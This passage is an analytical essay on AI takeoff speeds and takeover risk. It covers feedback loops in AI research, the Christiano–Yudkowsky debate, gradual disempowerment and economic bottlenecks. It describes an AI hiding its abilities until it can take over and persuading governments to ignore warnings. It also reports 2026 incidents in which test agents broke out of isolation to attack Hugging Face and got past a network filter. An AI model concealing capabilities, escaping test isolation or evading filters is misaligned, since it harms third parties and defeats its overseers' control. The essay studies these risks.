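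Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough, but only if the fourfold gain is real. With the gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey, the same calculation gives a required increase of about four to seven times, close to Naam's range.

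The result is just as sensitive to the pace of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all parts of training are included. If research effort still tripled each year, the return on effort would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%. A gain of 9% per point would then cross it. The loop is also getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the 16 points may therefore understate what the latest point adds.

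Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's October findings weaken that argument, but he could still be right that the loop is weak, because even a weak loop can speed up progress temporarily.

In practice, the amount of hardware will grow, which makes acceleration easier. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and those chips help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the software loop, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. The economic loop is slower, because companies have to build factories, power supplies and data centres.

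Experts have moved towards expecting a faster feedback loop in AI research, though the survey questions differ. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong prediction record) gave 8%. In another survey that year, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026).

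METR's October report led several forecasters to shorten their estimates. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had already said.

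## Whether society would experience transformative AI as a break

Christiano's new forecast is notable because he had long been the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, meaning a gradual transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly five times the average between 2000 and 2019.

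Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but it would be moderate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, which AI Impacts quotes. Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

Christiano argues mainly that people can usually build a worse version of a technology some time before the best one, and that the worse version is usually almost as useful. AI that does research or office work fairly well should therefore transform the economy before anyone builds AI that does it superbly. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

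Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why it matters whether takeoff is gradual or sudden. In a gradual takeoff, researchers could learn from systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments would have time to react, but many competing companies and states would shape the outcome. In a sudden takeoff, safety methods would have to work the first time, and whoever built the first transformative AI would mostly control the outcome.

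### A smooth curve that fails the test

An economy can fail Christiano's test without any jump. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Total output | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
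| Growth in the past year | 1% | 2% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 100% |

If people's output stays at 1 and AI output triples from A to 3A in a year, total output goes from 1 + A to 1 + 3A. It at least doubles only if A is at least 1, so the first one-year doubling starts when AI and people produce equal amounts. Total output grew by a factor of 1.98 in the four years before that, so this economy narrowly fails the test.

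Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If human output grew by 0.5% a year, total output would more than double in those four years. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year instead of tripling, total output would grow 2.9-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling. If AI output grew fivefold a year, the increase would be only 1.3-fold.

Christiano has used the same model. He later raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%. He put most of that probability on paths close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff. A path that narrowly failed the test would feel much the same to people living through it as one that passed. In the table, they would see growth of 7%, far above the recent average, about two years before the first one-year doubling began.

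### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky expects no such warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, he predicted that output would keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He accepts that every technology has precursors but denies that they must have much effect. For example, the Wright brothers' early prototypes did not fly 80% slower than their successful aeroplane.

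He also thinks regulation will keep moderately capable AI from showing up in economic output. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and approval takes far longer, so AI that designs one in an hour would save little time. An AI that wanted to take over might also hide its abilities until it could win. It would have reason to wait if it could conceal 95% of what it was doing and reason to act if it could conceal everything, so a small improvement could cause a large change in behaviour.

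Another of his examples is Fermi's pile, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical but was still producing hardly any power. Fermi knew from his neutron counts that the threshold was close, however. So although the pile shows that a precursor can have little effect, it is a poor example of a change without warning. Economic output may be the wrong measurement to watch for AI, as power was for the pile, but another measurement could still give warning.

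Yudkowsky relies most on the evolution of humans from apes. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities went unused. He expects AI companies to find such improvements early because they are trying to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that a small change in design can unlock many abilities at once, whether or not anyone was looking for it.

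Astral Codex Ten agrees with Christiano about the apes but complains that both men choose comparisons that suit their arguments. Christiano's answer weakens the analogy, but only if companies can find improvements one at a time. If some useful abilities only work in combination, companies could try hard and still get them all at once.

### Points of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that economic output is a poor guide to what matters most, which is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This point of no return could come before growth speeds up, because the abilities needed to take control may differ from those needed to transform an economy and may take effect sooner.

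AI might change who holds political power before it transforms the economy. Suppose a very capable AI costs a million dollars a day to run. That is far too expensive for replacing office workers, but a political faction might pay it for advice on how to win. Transforming the economy would also require new factories and products, which take years to build, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not have to conquer anyone if it could persuade governments to keep ignoring the people who warned about it, which would give it time to gain power.

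Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output had barely deviated from its old trend. Christiano objected that growth had already accelerated in the countries that mattered. Britain's population, for instance, grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

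Both could be right about the colonial case, because a world average can hide an acceleration in one place, as the coast-wide average did in the Baltic. For AI, a few companies would be the equivalent of Britain, so their internal pace of research might give a warning that world output did not. The objection doesn't refute Kokotajlo's more general claim, which is only that nobody has shown the two dates to be close together, not that the point of no return must come first.

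### Losing influence without a single event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of human control without a takeover, a sudden gain in AI capability or a plan by any AI system. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments also rely on working taxpayers and obedient soldiers.

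If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. Governments that depend on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to voters. Companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for governments to protect human jobs, and each of these steps could be legal and profitable.

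If output grew tenfold while total wages stayed the same, wages that started at 60% of output would fall to 6%. Workers would be no poorer, but companies would have much less reason to produce what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and point out that it could look like prosperity by the usual economic measures. In their more extreme case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

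This would be an irreversible change without a jump, and possibly without a kink that anyone found alarming. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario includes only feedbacks that make matters worse. In his view, people who are losing their jobs and influence would organise, strike, vote and demand new laws. Their expectations could even cause an abrupt social change, which he calls a social singularity, before AI was capable of much. A rumour can ruin a healthy bank in the same way, when depositors rush to withdraw their money.

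Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect it to weaken as people lose the economic power that makes strikes and votes effective. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest early on, while employers still need workers. The outcome depends on how quickly people would respond compared with how quickly they would lose the power to do so, which neither side estimates.

### The slow spread of new technology

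The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change. They compare AI to electricity and call it a normal technology, meaning that people should treat it like other powerful, widely useful technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their argument, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology separates four stages: developers create a capability, they build it into products, users learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model mainly speeds up the first stage. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology exists and the drawbacks of not adopting it are obvious.

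They also warn against counting users. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, but almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training new radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

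Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI feels like a sudden change even to them. People once had several years to get used to a new technology while its price fell. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so they have to decide immediately whether to use it, even if most decide not to. Society could therefore experience a break in what technology is available long before a break in how people work.

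*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their choice of comparison and their account of how technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they think self-improvement could not remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as regulation. That is plausible for hospitals and airports, but less so for AI research, where a company can adopt its own tools without outside approval.

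### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a related reason to expect slow growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Suppose AI does some share of all work instantly and for free, and workers move to whatever is left. The remaining work then limits output, as in Amdahl's law.

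| Share of work that AI does | 2% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | 1.02 times | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so Jones reckons that even an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Most of the gain from automation comes from automating the last few tasks.

Weak links make it easier for the economy to pass Christiano's test. If AI took over another 10% of all work each year, output would first double in a single year when AI's share rose from 80% to 90%. Output would already have tripled over the previous four years, so the economy would pass. It would fail only if AI took over all the work in less than four years.

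*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American data to estimate how much faster machines improve than workers at the same tasks. The March draft puts the difference at 3 percentage points a year or more, and an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put it at 5 or more. A difference of 3 points a year compounds to a lead of about 80% after 20 years, so the gain from automating a task is gradual. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation.

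Their forecasts differ greatly from those of many AI researchers. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites estimates from an early draft in which AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double output in less than six years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, which would double output in less than three years.

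The theory does not settle which forecast is right. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a model by Restrepo in which output can grow in proportion to computing power once AI can do every essential task. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones, and notes that he expects AI itself to keep improving very quickly. The disagreement is mostly about how soon AI will be able to do the hardest tasks.

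Weak links don't slow the dangers in the same way. Jones points out that an attacker needs to break only one link, so AI that is superb at programming and mediocre at everything else could do enormous damage to the financial system while adding little to growth. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a disaster could come well before an economic boom.

### Adoption, output and jobs in 2026

By August 2026, 22% of American firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to Census figures reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, the share would take almost five more years to reach half. Large companies were moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of those with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year before. But the share reporting any effect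 on profits was unchanged at 37%.

AI is most advanced in programming, but the weak links are visible there too. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Employment has changed more sharply for some young workers than for the workforce as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that there was no widespread displacement of workers, but that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. If it did, new graduates may already have experienced a break that their older colleagues have not.

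These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but most fast-takeoff scenarios also predict an ordinary economy until late in the takeoff. In the earlier example, AI output was about 1% of human output four years before the first one-year doubling. In August 2026, news reports put the annualised revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic at over $40 billion and $65 billion, together roughly 0.1% of world output. If revenue were a good measure of AI output and tripled every year, it would take a little over six years to match the rest of the economy.

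OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, which is close to the boundary of Christiano's test. Revenue is only a rough guide, since AI may be worth much more to customers than they pay for it, and such growth may not last. Christiano has said that a slow takeoff would be very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before transformative AI arrived. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff counted as slow would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

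One of Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific predictions looks weaker. They expected AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not necessarily against the donor's interests, so this result does not quite test the prediction.

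### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got past a network filter. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused all other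 training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample. It happened during testing, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented it.

The pauses are also evidence that companies will sometimes give up speed for safety, as Jedlička's criticism would suggest. But they came after the harm, the companies decided when to end most of them, and they were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Kulveit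 and colleagues describe this competitive pressure.

The Epoch index shows no obvious slowdown after the August pauses, since Claude Fable 5.2 was above trend in November. But a delay of a few weeks would be hard to see in the index, and some effects of the pauses may come later.

### AI as an invasive species

Several researchers have compared AI to an invasive species. Dan Hendrycks does so in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and, with two co-authors, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). He argues that companies will keep and copy the AI systems that compete best, which could favour selfish behaviour even if nobody intends it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, prefers this comparison to one between predator and prey, because companies design AI to do what people do. An invasive species can displace a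 native one by competing for the same niche, without eating it.

The birds of Guam had evolved no defence against the brown tree snake. People's defences against AI are mostly laws, security and institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues would say that many of these are similarly unprepared. No government has had to manage without its citizens' labour, so none has needed a way to ensure that it would keep serving them if it no longer needed their labour. But people can change laws much faster than birds can evolve defences.

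The lag phase is a weaker parallel. AI is still a tiny part of the economy and could quickly become a large one if it kept multiplying. But the spiny water flea went unnoticed for a century because hardly anyone was looking, while AI companies advertise their progress. Outsiders can still miss what unreleased models are able to do, or what agents do during a test.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejects the view of AI as a separate species that acts for itself, and stresses the role of institutions. *Darwin in the machine* (Nugent, 2025) also questions accounts that use biological language to portray AI systems as independent individuals. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) finds ecology more useful and derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models. How useful these indicators are depends on how closely AI systems resemble living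 populations.

That match is poor in one important respect, because a snake needs only food and a mate to reproduce, while a model gets more copies only if someone supplies chips and electricity. Whether a model crosses the threshold for growth therefore depends largely on whether companies expect additional copies to earn more than they cost. Developers also choose what a model learns, though not always successfully, and can retrain or delete it. The low share of introduced species that do serious harm is not a reason to expect AI to be safe, because most of those species arrived by accident or for some narrow purpose, whereas companies are trying to make AI good at everything.

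An introduced species or technology can do harm even when someone owns it. Fox owners released their animals on hundreds of Aleutian islands because fur was profitable, and the foxes reduced the seabird populations. The ability to switch AI off is a better safeguard than ownership, and no island had an equivalent against its foxes, but it works only while people can use it without causing serious harm. If hospitals, power grids and governments came to depend on AI as they now depend on electricity, switching it off could kill a great many people, and the change would be practically irreversible even if every data centre were still under human control.
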